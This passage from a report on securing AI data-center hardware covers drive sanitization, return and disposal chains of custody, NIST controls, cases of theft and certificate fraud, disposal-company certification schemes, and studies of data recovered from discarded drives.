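The switch probably holds no weights, but its settings may include passwords, private keys and details of the network's layout. Many such devices offer only a factory reset. Under the draft, a reset counts as a "clear" if nobody can retrieve the old data through the device's normal interface. A laboratory might still recover the data from the chips.

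Changing the passwords and keys stored on a switch makes old copies of them useless, but a developer can't revoke copied model weights in the same way. Anyone who reads the switch's storage could still learn how the network is laid out. This wouldn't matter if the switch were moving to another rack in the same network, but selling it might justify removing and destroying the storage first.

### Whether to destroy working drives

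CHIPS Alliance reported that cloud providers destroy drives by default because they don't trust built-in erase functions. It was describing the industry in general, so individual companies may already reuse some drives.

The distrust of erasure has a reasonable basis. Cigent's *Verified Storage Device Sanitization as a Reliable Alternative to Device Destruction* traces mandatory destruction to studies in which standard erase commands gave inconsistent results. Cigent thinks verified erasure has made the requirement outdated, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

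A witness can confirm that a drive was destroyed without knowing anything about its firmware, but this is harder at a large site. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight accelerators and ten SSDs per server, has 125,000 SSDs. Watching them all go into a disintegrator, at one every ten seconds, would take about 350 hours, and the witness would also have to match serial numbers. A tired witness might not notice that someone had swapped a valuable drive for a worthless one.

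Someone also has to carry the drives to the machine, and until then they may still be readable. A purge can run while the drive is in the server, before a technician touches it, and software can automatically record the serial number and result. For a developer worried about its own repair staff, this is a better reason to purge drives than their resale value.

Environmental concerns also favor reuse. Hatfield (2022) objects in *IEEE 2883 Standard* that widespread shredding of hard disks prevents people from reusing them or recovering materials such as rare-earth magnets. SSDs have no such magnets, but shredding them still wastes working equipment. Suhler suggests purging and reusing a device, or taking it apart and recycling the components. Chandramouli and colleagues say destruction is becoming less acceptable to many organizations.

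Organizations also sometimes reuse drives that still hold data, which is an easy mistake to make. Connolly cites a 2026 Blancco report in which more than 30% of enterprises had a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from redeploying drives or devices that still held data. Blancco sells software to prevent this, so its figures may be biased.

Destroying used drives instead of selling them would cost a frontier developer relatively little. If used SSDs sold for $200 each, which is a guess, destroying all 125,000 would lose it $25 million in sales, about 1% of the accelerators' estimated $2 billion cost. A developer can therefore afford to destroy every departing drive that held unreleased weights. It should still first purge each working drive while it is in the server. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft suggests a similar combination for office computers, with a cryptographic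 erase at the user's desk before the drive goes to a sanitization facility.

For drives that stay in the company, purging and reuse are easier to justify, because a failed erase would expose the data to fewer people. But Chandramouli and colleagues list what counts as "proof" of sanitization as an open question for standards writers. In 2024, Suhler said an IEEE group was exploring a certification program for sanitization. A developer that wants stronger evidence now could purge a few drives of each model it uses and pay a laboratory to read their flash chips.

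## Who holds a failed part after it leaves the rack?

A failed drive or accelerator may pass from a technician to a storekeeper, a courier and a repair company, and then to another customer as a refurbished spare. If nobody erases the part first, its data goes with it.

Warranty returns usually go through a process called return merchandise authorization (RMA). The customer reports the fault, and the manufacturer approves the return and issues a number. Everyone who handles the part should then record it under that number.

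### From the rack to a refurbished part

The table shows a typical return. Every handover also needs a record of the part's serial number, the time, and the names of the people giving and receiving it.

| Holder | What else to record | What an insider could do before the next record |
|---|---|---|
| Technician at the rack | Repair ticket, server and slot | Keep the part and hand in a similar one |
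| Storekeeper of a locked cage | Shelf position and every later removal | Copy a drive overnight and put it back |
| Guard at the loading dock | Approval to remove the part, seal number, courier's identity | Give the box to an impostor |
| Courier | A scan at every stop | Open the box, or report it lost |
| Staff at the manufacturer's depot | Condition of the seal and contents of the box | Take a part before recording its arrival |
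| Repair company | Test results, replaced components, proof of erasure | Read data during testing |
| Reseller | Proof of erasure and the next owner | Sell the part without erasing it |

Copying is the hardest of these to notice. Someone could copy a whole drive within minutes, and the drive would still arrive with the right serial number. The records might show an unexplained delay, such as an hour for a move from a rack to a cage on the same floor, but only if staff note both departure and arrival times.

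Manufacturers often fill warranty claims with refurbished parts, so used parts also come into the data center. A replacement board may have spent months in someone else's server, which is another reason to test spares before installing them.

### Advance replacement and drive retention

Under advance replacement, the manufacturer ships a working part before it receives the failed one, which speeds up repairs. The developer must return the failed part by a deadline or pay for the replacement. This gives the developer a financial reason to send the part away before checking what data it holds.

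The deadline has one security benefit. The manufacturer expects a particular part and will send a bill if nothing arrives, so someone outside the data center has a reason to notice a loss.

Server makers also sell contracts, often called media retention, that let customers keep failed drives and still receive replacements. Dell and HPE have long offered them, and NVIDIA has one for its DGX servers. Basic contracts usually cover only drives, so a developer that wants to keep accelerator boards or management modules needs broader terms. Large AI developers probably negotiate the prices, deadlines and covered parts privately.

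Without such a contract, a developer can pay for the drives it doesn't return. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators might have 120 to 400 SSD faults a year, based on earlier estimates. If a replacement costs $1,000, which is a guess, keeping every failed drive would cost $120,000 to $400,000 a year. That is a small price for never shipping a drive that held weights. Keeping every failed accelerator, though, could cost tens of millions of dollars.

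If a developer is entitled to keep its failed drives, the manufacturer won't bill it for one that a technician steals. The developer therefore has to count these drives itself until it destroys them.

### NIST's rules for parts that leave

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) requires, under control MA-2, that a designated person explicitly approve the removal of any component for off-site maintenance, repair or replacement, and that the operator sanitize the component first. Useful records include the date and time, the names of the workers and their escort, and the parts removed or replaced. After the repair, the operator must check that any affected security controls still work.

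The operator decides who approves removals and which information to erase. A developer therefore has to put model weights on its own list of information to erase. It also needs a separate rule for drives too broken to erase, and the safest rule is to keep them.

SP 800-171, which RAND includes in SL3, has a similar requirement for sensitive government information. The guidance in CSF Tools' *3.7* explicitly applies it to warranty work, so it also covers free repairs by the manufacturer.

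Control MA-3 covers the tools used for maintenance. A visiting engineer's laptop might collect logs or a copy of a server's memory while diagnosing a fault, and the data could then leave even if every drive stays. MA-3(3) gives the operator four options before such equipment leaves:

- Verify that it contains none of the organization's information.
- Sanitize or destroy it.
- Keep it in the building.
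- Get an exemption from a designated person.

CSF Tools' *MA-3* lists this rule in NIST's Moderate and High baselines. The exemption could weaken the rule considerably if a busy manager signs one for every visit. Tools are also a risk when they come back. NIST's supply-chain guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MA-3(3) Prevent Unauthorized Removal*, warns that while a tool is outside the owner's control, someone could alter it, infect it with malware or replace it with a counterfeit.

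The NIST control PE-16 requires the operator to authorize and control the components that enter and leave the facility, and to keep records of them. Open Security Architecture's *PE-16 Delivery and Removal* shows that the control applies at every baseline, including Low, but that NIST dropped the word "monitors" from the latest revision. The guidance suggests keeping delivery areas away from the computers and stored media.

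While a drive is in transit, MP-5 requires the operator to protect it, document the trip and remain accountable for it. NIST mentions encryption and locked containers as possible protections. An optional addition calls for an identified custodian, who may transfer the role as long as it is always clear who holds it. Having a custodian is probably more useful than extra tracking scans, because each custodian has a reason to inspect the box before accepting it.

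### Finding two missing drives

Suppose a developer's repair software lists 200 removed drives, and the manufacturer's depot reports receiving 198. The totals don't show which drives are missing, or even how many. The depot may have received 197 of the listed drives and one that nobody recorded removing, in which case three are missing.

Comparing serial numbers at each handover gives a better answer. In this invented example, every drive the depot received is on the original list:

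| Record | Drives listed | Missing since the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| Removed from servers | 200 | |
| Placed in the cage | 200 | None |
| Collected by the courier | 199 | Drive A |
| Received at the depot | 198 | Drive B |

Drive A reached the cage but not the courier, so investigators should search the shelves, check whether the developer kept the drive under a retention contract, and find out who opened the cage before the pickup. Drive B left with the courier, so they need to check the courier's scans and the condition of the seal, and search the depot's unopened boxes.

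They also need to know what each drive held, whether it was encrypted and where the key is. If drive B was encrypted by software and the key is on another system, the developer can delete every copy of the key and continue the search with less urgency. If drive A held unencrypted user records, the developer should immediately treat the loss as a possible data breach and change any passwords or keys that were stored on it.

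Clerical errors make real losses harder to identify. Two hundred drives with four records each produce 800 entries. If 1% are wrong, the developer has eight false leads to investigate along with the two real losses. Barcode scanners would prevent most typing mistakes, but they wouldn't catch a barcode attached to the wrong part.

The developer should also compare the records before 200 drives accumulate, which at 400 faults a year would take six months, longer than many operators keep camera footage. Software could compare them every day and raise an alarm when a drive takes more than two days to reach the next stage.

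### False serial numbers

All of this assumes that labels are genuine. *Alameda County Resident Pleads Guilty To Wire Fraud*, a 2017 press release from the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes a public school district employee who exploited that assumption for more than six years. He used the district's warranty contract to order replacement parts from a maker of networking equipment. He created false identities, had parts sent to his home and other addresses, and sold some of them online.

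The manufacturer required him to return the failed parts, so he sent bogus ones with forged or altered serial labels. He admitted making more than $1 million in fraudulent claims. The length of the scheme suggests that the manufacturer often relied on the labels alone, at least for his returns. He wanted parts to sell, but an insider could use the same method to keep a genuine failed drive and return a worthless one.

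In a much larger case, federal prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, with conspiring to divert whole AI servers to China in violation of export controls (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, press release, US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York).

According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China when the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's inspectors. They allegedly reused some replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and labels and attach them to the replicas and their boxes, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

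These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* that Supermicro is not a defendant and said it was cooperating with the investigation. NVIDIA told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Owners of those systems would have to find spare parts elsewhere, which could make fraudulent warranty claims more profitable.

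Switching on a few servers would have exposed replicas on this scale. If half the machines in a warehouse are fake, an inspector who tests ten at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding no fakes. But if 2 of 200 returned drives are fake, testing ten at random gives only about a 10% chance of finding one. Random testing is therefore a good way to detect mass fraud, but it is likely to miss the theft of a single drive.

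### Stronger ways to identify a part

A part can have a cryptographic identity, which is much harder to fake than a sticker. As in attestation, a chip in the part signs a random number with a secret key that the manufacturer has certified. Copying the label doesn't help a thief, because the substitute lacks the key.

Unfortunately, a failed part may be too broken to respond. Monitoring software should therefore record each part's identity and slot while it still works. After a failure, the operator needs physical checks as well:

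| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Printed serial number | Honest mix-ups | A forged or moved label |
| Cryptographic identity | A substitute for a working part | A swapped dead part, or changes to other chips on the same board |
| Numbered seal on the container | Someone opening the box after packing | Theft before packing, or a well-made copy of the seal |
| Weight | A missing part or a crude replica | A substitute of the same model |

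Weighing detects missing parts best in small boxes. If a drive weighs 100 g, removing one from a box of twenty reduces the weight of the contents by 5%. Removing the same drive from a 168 kg DGX B300 server reduces the weight by only 0.06%, and a thief could make up the difference with a few screws.

The person who removes a part shouldn't be the only one who packs and seals it, since a seal doesn't stop someone from packing the wrong part. The sender should also give the seal number, weight and photographs directly to the depot, so that a courier who swaps the contents can't change those records too.

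### Snooping by repair technicians

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often companies that repair AI hardware look at customers' data. The closest evidence comes from consumer laptops. For *No Privacy in the Electronics Repair Industry* (2022), Ceci, Stegman and Khan of the University of Guelph took laptops to Canadian repair services 16 times in late 2021. They had disabled the audio driver, a fault that technicians could fix without opening the owner's files.

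The laptops contained documents, browsing history, the login details for a cryptocurrency wallet, and revealing photographs used with their subjects' consent. Hidden software logged what the technicians did. Two services fixed the laptop while the researcher waited, and the logs from two other visits were unrecoverable, which left 12 visits with usable evidence.

Technicians looked at personal data in six of the 12. In two cases they copied data to another device, and in one of those the data included a file of passwords. In three, they cleared traces of what they had done. Another technician viewed enlarged thumbnails, which left nothing in the computer's list of recent files.

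With so few visits, the true rate among similar services could plausibly be between about 20% and 80%. The rate for AI hardware could also be very different. These technicians had a working computer, its password and obviously private photographs, while a depot worker may have only an unlabeled drive and no password. Reading that drive would take more effort and probably more intent.

The study is still good evidence that some repair workers will look at data they don't need if nothing stops them. Ceci and colleagues also asked 11 services to replace a laptop battery, which didn't require logging in, and ten of them asked for the password anyway. None posted a privacy notice, and one described its protection of customers' data as an honor system. A developer should therefore remove the drives before returning a server and refuse to supply passwords with it. It also can't rely on logs in the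 returned machine to show what happened during the repair.

### The SAP drives on eBay

In November 2022, the software company SAP lost four SSDs from its data center in Walldorf, Germany. According to Malwarebytes' *Company finds lost SSD—and confidential data—for sale on eBay* (2023), which cites *The Register*'s sources, the drives went from a supposedly secure location to an unsecured building in the headquarters complex, and someone took them from there. An SAP employee later saw one on eBay and bought it.

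The SSD found on eBay held personal records of more than 100 SAP employees, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Lost SSD from SAP data center found on eBay*. Three other drives were still missing. SAP's investigation reportedly found that nobody physically checked people leaving the data center. This was reportedly the fifth time in two years that disks had disappeared from the company's European sites.

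SAP told *The Register* it had no evidence that confidential customer data or personally identifiable information had left the company on these disks. That statement is hard to reconcile with the reported contents of the drive on eBay, and the public accounts don't explain the discrepancy.

If the account is right, a search at the data center's exit might not have been enough. A guard could have approved the move to the other building, where the drives were easier to steal. A part needs the same protection at its destination as it had in the rack, at least until someone erases or destroys it.

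### Thefts in transit

Most of the AI hardware stolen in transit in 2026 appears to have been new equipment on its way to data centers. In one theft Wilkins describes, another driver rammed the unmarked police car escorting a trailer to a site in Fayetteville, Georgia. Investigators found the trailer days later without its $13 million cargo. In a similar theft, a $10 million server rack bound for Texas disappeared after someone rammed the escort and manipulated the GPS tracker.

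*Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* (Tom's Hardware) reports a $38 million theft in Reno, Nevada, this year. *More Than $11 Million In Nvidia Hardware Stolen From Truck* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a theft by deception, in which a truck with a food transport company's logo collected $11.4 million of NVIDIA hardware and disappeared after leaving Oakland.

Insiders may help choose the targets. In *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026), a supply-chain security executive says that international crime groups have recruited or placed people among drivers and warehouse operators. The executive's company sells protection against such thefts, so it has an interest in emphasizing the threat. The article also cites an April FBI warning about criminals who hack into shipping systems and impersonate legitimate businesses to redirect deliveries.

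Cargo theft overall has become less frequent but more costly per theft. Rogelberg cites data from the analytics firm Verisk CargoNet, which counted 3,594 incidents for 2025, about 7% fewer than in 2024, while the average value rose from around $200,000 to nearly $275,000. These figures cover every kind of cargo, so they don't show how much of the increase came from AI equipment.

### Theft for resale and theft of data

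Thieves who want money prefer pallets of new accelerators and have little reason to care who ordered them. Someone who wants data needs a used drive from a particular customer, which may be worthless as hardware. The data thief may also copy the drive and let it continue to the depot so that nobody reports a theft.

A shipment's insured value is a poor guide to how much protection it needs. Twenty dead 3.84 TB drives might have no insured value but could still hold up to 77 TB of data. A company that assigns escorts by insured value would send them by ordinary courier.

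A theft for resale can still expose data. The person who sold SAP's drive on eBay was probably after money, but any buyer could have read the employees' records. Data could also be exposed if thieves hijacked a truck moving used servers between data centers. Rogelberg reports that smugglers send stolen AI hardware to countries including China and Russia, so the drives could be hard to recover.

After any theft, the developer should first find out which drives were on board and whether they were encrypted, whatever the thieves seemed to want. It can make this easier by removing the drives before shipping a used server. If the drives also have to be moved, it should encrypt them, keep the keys on another system, and send the drives separately with a named custodian.

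## Can disposal companies and their certificates be trusted?

Retired servers usually go to an IT asset disposition (ITAD) company, which collects them, erases or destroys the data, and resells or recycles the hardware. It then gives the customer a certificate of destruction stating that it wiped or destroyed the listed items. In a recent US criminal case, customers received these certificates for devices that a disposal company's driver had sold to second-hand shops.

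### The motive to resell

ITAD companies charge for collection, wiping and shredding, and also earn money by selling working equipment and parts. They often share the resale income with the customer. This works well for equipment the customer is happy to see resold, but it may tempt the company to sell working equipment that the customer wants destroyed.

Suppose a company charges $10 to shred a drive that would sell for $200 (both figures are guesses). It would earn $210 instead of $10 by selling the drive and reporting it as shredded. Doing so would risk its contracts and reputation, so most companies probably don't. A driver who steals the drive has less to lose and keeps the full $200.

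Payment terms can also encourage false certificates. In the criminal case, contracts required the company to certify destruction before customers paid, so it had a reason to issue certificates promptly.

### The Parekh case

Nikhil Parekh drove for an ITAD company near Washington, D.C., from February 2019 to September 2023. Staub (2025), in *ITAD employee admits to stealing and reselling devices*, identified his employer, unnamed in the court documents, as Wisetek, an Irish company that Iron Mountain bought in September 2024. Wisetek's drivers shredded equipment in a truck at the customer's site or took it to a secure facility.

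Parekh admitted in the *Statement of Offense in Support of Guilty Plea* (2025) that he and others stole equipment from about July 2022 to August 2023. The company often sent him and one of his accomplices to the same jobs. They took custody of a customer's devices, scanned them into the company's system, and then removed some from the pallets. They sometimes drove straight to an electronics reseller and sometimes kept the devices until they were ready to sell. They also acquired devices that other employees had collected.

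In March 2023, the pair went to Landover, Maryland, for an on-site shredding job at a US government agency's warehouse. Over two days, they took possession of more than 400 laptops, 1,300 smartphones and 70 servers. It is unclear how many of these they stole.

That July, Parekh left a batch of devices with a reseller in Haymarket, Virginia. Many still had government asset tags, and at least one was connected to government cloud software. Parekh admitted to the shop's owner that the devices were supposed to be destroyed. The owner paid a first installment of $1,000, and Parekh sent $300 of it to his accomplice.

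A shop employee noticed the tags and emailed the US Capitol Police, according to *Guilty Plea in Theft and Sale of Hundreds of Government-Issued Phones* (2025), a Justice Department press release that the US Agency for International Development's inspector general also published. On 2 August, investigators at the shop found 258 devices from Parekh's deliveries. They traced 90 to two government agencies and the rest to other agencies and private organizations. Parekh and his accomplices had caused the company to certify that it had wiped and destroyed the stolen devices.

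In the *Government's Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2025), prosecutors wrote that Parekh had difficulty recalling how many thousands of devices he had taken. Investigators seized just over 500 from resellers, which is at most about a quarter of the total if he took 2,000 or more. Parekh had told the Haymarket reseller that only 10–15% of the devices were "clean", which prosecutors took to mean unused or nearly unused.

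Wisetek fired Parekh after discovering the scheme, but he joined a similar company and did much the same there. When agents searched his home in June 2024, they found devices from his new employer's customers.

Parekh faced up to five years in prison. In May 2025, the court sentenced him to a year of probation and ordered him to pay about $10,000 in fines and restitution, according to Staub's *Former Wisetek driver sentenced for ITAD theft* (2025). Prosecutors had recommended probation, partly because he cooperated from the start and had no criminal record. They based their sentencing calculation on a loss of $10,000 and added nothing for the exposed data.

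Iron Mountain called the thefts an "isolated historical incident", which is hard to reconcile with the involvement of several employees. Parekh told investigators that the misconduct was pervasive and easy, although he had an interest in spreading the blame. The case also shows a limit of two-person work, since both members of the pair were stealing.

### Four certification schemes

Customers often choose a disposal company by its certifications. The table compares four schemes, using i-SIGMA's *Certification Specifications Reference Manual* (2026) for NAID AAA and ADISA's *ICT Asset Recovery Standard 8.0 Part 1* (2026) for the British scheme. The information on yearly audits for R2v3 and e-Stewards comes from the Washington State Department of Ecology's account of a recycler that holds both certifications.

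| | NAID AAA | R2v3 | e-Stewards | ADISA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | i-SIGMA, a trade association | Sustainable Electronics Recycling International (SERI) | Basel Action Network, an environmental group | ADISA Certification Limited, a UK company |
| Main subjects | Data destruction, staff and site security | Recycling, safety and data security | Recycling, exports and safety, with NAID AAA for data security | Data destruction, transport and UK data protection law |
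| Frequency | Yearly renewal, with an audit of each site at least every three years | Yearly | Yearly | Two-day site audit, then surveillance audits |
| Notice | Some audits scheduled, others random and unannounced | Usually scheduled | Usually scheduled, plus NAID's unannounced audits | Explained in a manual available on request |
| After a failure | Fines, repeat audits, suspension or removal | Corrective action, which SERI rarely publicizes | Investigation of serious violations, sometimes with published findings | Corrective action |

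A company with several of these certificates may have had less independent scrutiny than it seems. Jim Puckett, the founder of the Basel Action Network, wrote that e-Stewards had "outsourced data security requirements to NAID", in a comment reproduced in *e-Stewards now investigating the matter*. The e-Stewards and NAID certificates therefore depend largely on the same audit for data security.

Unannounced audits seem to catch far more violations than scheduled ones. *Tough, unannounced audits critical to any security certification program* (Johnson, 2013) reported that unannounced audits found six times as many when NAID introduced them. NAID then doubled their frequency and halved the number of scheduled audits. Johnson was NAID's chief executive and gave no underlying counts, but companies plausibly behave better when they know an auditor is coming. Parekh's thefts at Wisetek lasted about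 13 months, which could fit between two scheduled audits three years apart.

### Gaps in the NAID rules

NAID AAA has the most detailed public rules on staff. Companies must check seven years of criminal records and employment history before giving someone access to customers' media, and repeat the criminal check every three years. Parekh had no criminal record, so he would probably have passed the first criminal check. The employment check has to cover only where and when a person worked, so his next employer might not have learned from it why he left Wisetek. Contractors are exempt from the employment check.

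NAID's rules for destroying SSDs are weak for a developer worried about skilled attackers. They require the drive to be too damaged to use, but a hole through its circuit board could do that while leaving most of the flash chips intact. ADISA's *ICT Asset Recovery Standard 8.0 Part 2* (2026) requires operators to look for intact flash chips in the shredder and among the fragments.

To test wiping, NAID's auditor gives the company two drives containing known data to erase and randomly picks two more that the company has already processed. A data-recovery service then examines all four, and the company fails if the service can retrieve any data by conventional means. But if 10% of the company's wiped drives still held data, both randomly picked drives would be clean 81% of the time. A drive could also pass while its flash memory still held old copies of data that could be found only by reading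 the chips directly.

NAID requires companies to record serial numbers for destroyed drives unless the customer signs an opt-out. For SSDs, the requirement applies "where possible". A developer should refuse the opt-out, because no one can tell which drive is missing from a count of destroyed drives.

A company's first violation of one of i-SIGMA's most serious rules carries a $1,000 fine, the assumed resale value of five used SSDs. Repeated violations lead to new audits and possibly the loss of certification, which would probably cost the company far more in lost contracts. A suspended company can continue to operate as a certified member, but i-SIGMA posts a notice of the suspension on its website, so customers should check the company's status there before each large job.

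### ADISA's three levels

ADISA recognizes that destruction inside a truck is out of the customer's sight and creates an opportunity for insider theft. How strictly it guards against this depends on the customer's Data Impact Assurance Level:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count at handover | Boxes or pallets | Items of each type | Serial numbers or other unique identifiers |
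| Tracking of the truck | Stored GPS history | Alert if it stops | Alert if it leaves the planned route, or an escort from the customer |
| Destruction in the truck | Inventory before items leave the building | Camera films the loading | Each item scanned or photographed as well |
| Checks after wiping | At least 10 items a month | At least 10 items a week | Every item |

A developer that destroys drives with unreleased weights should want Level 3, but it won't necessarily get that level under ADISA's scoring. The customer rates the threat, its tolerance for risk, the type of data and the total storage capacity. A developer that worries about governments and has a low tolerance for risk would score 5 out of 5 for those two factors together. Corporate secrets on a known number of drives totaling more than 10 TB would add 4, and three 3.84 TB cache drives exceed that capacity. The total of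 9 gives Level 3 if the developer also expects a breach to have a high impact on its business.

With a medium tolerance for risk, the total falls to 8, which gives Level 2. At that level, the disposal company counts the drives at pickup but may wait up to 24 hours after they reach its facility before tracking them individually. Before then, a driver could swap a valuable drive for a worthless one without changing the count.

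Level 3 also helps when a customer forgets that a server contains a drive. Under Level 1, the disposal company can log an unexpected drive and process it as usual. Under Level 3, it must set the drive aside, tell the customer and investigate. For an AI developer, that notice might be the first sign that its own technicians skipped a step.

ADISA appears to have more outside oversight than the other three schemes. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, approved ADISA's criteria in 2021 (*ADISA ICT Asset Recovery Certification 8.0*), and Britain's national accreditation body, UKAS, has accredited ADISA to certify companies (*Schedule of Accreditation*, 2026). But the current standard applies only to disposal companies in the UK.

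### The petition against the certifiers

In June 2025, Kyle Marks, who runs the ITAD consulting firm Retire-IT, started a petition called *Stop Data Breaches*. He asked i-SIGMA, SERI and the Basel Action Network to reform their audits and to investigate Wisetek, punish any violations and make the company notify affected customers. He argued that certifiers treat large companies more leniently than small ones, and that auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they assess choose and pay them. Marks's firm sells independent oversight of disposal projects, so it could benefit from distrust of the certifiers.

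Staub's *Petition calls for certification action after ITAD device theft* (2025) collected replies from SERI, e-Stewards and i-SIGMA. SERI's chief executive, Corey Dehmey, described the thefts as "one rogue employee's actions". He said the Maryland site's R2 certificate was inactive because the site had closed, which limited what SERI could do. He added that SERI was working with Wisetek to correct the cause. Puckett said e-Stewards had opened an investigation and had itself signed the petition. i-SIGMA promised a formal review.

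The certifiers have enforcement procedures, at least on paper. e-Stewards can look back five years for some kinds of serious misconduct, according to its *Evidentiary Report URT* (2025). It also published a *Letter of Outcome* (2025) after investigating workplace-safety violations at another recycler, Universal Recycling Technologies. None of the three certifiers appears to have published an outcome for Wisetek.

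It is also unclear which certificates Wisetek held during the thefts. According to the petition, it held all three, but Marks (2025) reported in *Confirmed! i-SIGMA Under Iron Mountain's Thumb* that i-SIGMA's chief executive later told him Wisetek was not NAID AAA certified at the time. i-SIGMA certified the company afterward, with a certificate valid until March 2025.

If Marks's account is correct, the case is not evidence that NAID's audits failed, but it would be unclear how Wisetek could have held an e-Stewards certificate, which requires NAID certification. Puckett called the possibility "very concerning". A customer should check that each certificate covers the site, service and date of the job.

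### What a certificate proves

A disposal company's certification shows that an auditor found it met a scheme's requirements at the time of the audit, but not that it handled a particular drive correctly. A certificate of destruction does refer to a particular job, but it usually comes from the company that did the work. It can establish what the company claimed, which may be useful in a lawsuit, but the claim may be false.

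Certifiers describe the value of their certificates in very different ways. In *Why Become Certified?*, i-SIGMA tells customers that NAID AAA certification meets their legal duty to vet a disposal company. But after the Wisetek thefts, it stated that secure destruction "is not achieved through certification alone" (i-SIGMA, 2025). ADISA offers customers no guarantee or indemnity.

In the Parekh case, the certificates were probably convincing because the company itself issued them. The thieves scanned devices before removing them, so the company's records would have shown the devices as received. If the company prepared its certificates from those records, a certificate could have listed every serial number correctly and still been false. The court documents don't show exactly how the company prepared the certificates.

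### Testing a disposal company with trackers

A customer can hide trackers in some of its discarded equipment and see where it goes. The Basel Action Network did this in the United States in the 2010s with about 200 old printers and monitors, and about a third went abroad. It was testing for illegal or irresponsible exports, so the results provide little evidence about data destruction. Recyclers can also pass equipment to other companies, so it is hard to tell from a tracker alone who broke the rules.

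The method would be a suitable test for theft, though. If employees steal 10% of a customer's devices at random, there is an 88% chance that they take at least one of 20 devices containing trackers. If they steal 1%, the chance is only 18%. A tracker is easier to hide in a server than in an SSD, so the test works better for whole machines than for loose drives.

### Evidence that would have exposed Parekh

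Marks told Staub that customers should compare their own list of shipped equipment with the disposal company's list of what it received. This comparison would reveal devices that disappeared before the company recorded them, but it would probably have missed most of Parekh's thefts, because he and his accomplice stole devices after scanning them. The customer also needs a record made when the devices are destroyed, preferably by someone other than the driver.

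| Evidence | Would it have exposed the thefts? |
|---|---|
| Customer's list matched to the pickup scan | Probably not, because the thieves scanned devices first |
| Customer's list matched to a second scan at the shredder | Yes, unless the thieves could fake the second scan |
| Customer's witness watching the shredder | Yes for on-site jobs, if the witness checked every device |
| GPS records of the truck | Possibly, if someone questioned a stop at a reseller |
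| Forensic tests of drives the company had wiped | No, because the stolen devices weren't among them |
| Trackers in some devices | Probably, given the number stolen |
| Wiping before handover | No, but it would have protected the data on wiped devices |

A customer that orders on-site destruction also needs someone to watch it. The agency that ordered the Landover shredding job later confirmed that 72 of the devices at the Haymarket shop were its own. The witness has to see each device enter the shredder and check its serial number against the customer's list. The witness should work for the customer and be a different person each time.

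Witnessing the destruction of failed drives takes little time. A large cluster might have 400 failed SSDs in a year. At one drive every ten seconds, a witness could watch them all go into a disintegrator in 67 minutes. Matching the serial numbers would add time, but the whole job should still take less than a day.

Random checks can also expose theft if the customer chooses the sample from its own list. After a pickup, the customer could choose 20 serial numbers at random and ask the company to produce those devices before destroying anything. If 10% of the devices were missing, the chance of finding at least one missing would again be 88%. An auditor who picks from the devices on the company's shelf, as in NAID's wiping test, can't choose one that a driver has already sold.

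Wiping devices before handover doesn't prevent theft, but it greatly reduces the harm. If Parekh had stolen only properly wiped devices, the agencies would have lost some old hardware and the money they paid for shredding that never happened. Wiping first is the best protection for an AI developer because it doesn't depend on the honesty of the disposal company's staff.

The developer's own staff can make mistakes or lie about wiping, so an outside laboratory should still test a random sample of the drives. Broken drives still need to be destroyed on site. ADISA requires this for drives that fail wiping at a customer's premises, unless the customer agrees in writing to let them leave. A developer should never agree to let a drive leave if it held unreleased weights or user records.

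## What has been found on discarded equipment?

For more than 20 years, researchers have bought used drives, phones and network equipment to check for earlier owners' data, and they have often found it. Most of those owners were ordinary companies and individuals, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI developers.

### The MIT drives

In 2003, MIT graduate students Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat published the first study to measure how much data is left on discarded drives. They bought 158 used drives for less than $1,000 from eBay and other sellers. According to MIT News, they found medical records, gigabytes of personal email and more than 5,000 credit card numbers, and only 12 of the drives had been properly sanitized. CBS News' *Haunted By Ghosts Of Hard Drives Past* reported that 129 of the drives worked. Of these, 69 had recoverable files and 49 contained "significant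 personal information".

Many sellers probably thought they had erased their drives. Garfinkel (2004) showed in *Remembrance of Data Passed* that formatting a 10 GB drive wrote to only 21,541 of its 20 million sectors, or about 0.1%. Formatting replaced the index of files but left nearly all of their contents in place. A California shop told Garfinkel that it sanitized drives with FDISK, a partitioning tool that wrote to even fewer sectors.

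By then Garfinkel had bought 235 drives and traced some of them to their owners. One came from a Chicago bank's cash machine and held a year of transactions, including more than 3,000 card numbers. The bank had hired a contractor to upgrade its machines, and the contractor had hired a subcontractor. The bank and the contractor both assumed that someone would sanitize the disks, but their contract didn't specify how. An AI developer with several layers of contractors could easily make the same mistake.

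In another case, a recycler charged $10 to recycle a woman's drive, then sold it to Garfinkel for $5. It still held her financial records and her will.

### Surveys in other countries

The British telecoms company BT and several universities began a series of yearly surveys in 2005. The first covered 92 British disks, of which 13% were faulty. *The 2016 Analysis of Information Remaining on Computer Hard Disks* (Martin, Jones and Alzaabi, 2016) reports that only 16% of the working disks were wiped.

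By 2008 the survey had grown to 338 disks from five countries. Jones, Dardick and colleagues could read 219 of them and found data on 158, or 72% (*The 2008 Analysis of Information Remaining on Disks Offered for Sale*, 2009). They reported that 36% of the readable disks had been wiped, but their country counts give 61 of 219, or 28%. The wiped share ranged from 5% in the United States to 53% in Germany.

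Some of these disks came from professionally run systems. One Australian seller advertised a server as unable to boot, but it started normally. It had belonged to a pension board and still held administrator passwords and network details. Three other disks came from an organization that provided IT support to banks. Someone had formatted them, but the researchers recovered network diagrams and procedures for remote access to the banks' networks.

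Martin and colleagues bought 40 disks from shops in the United Arab Emirates in 2016 and found data on 26 of the 33 they could read. They also found malware on 17.

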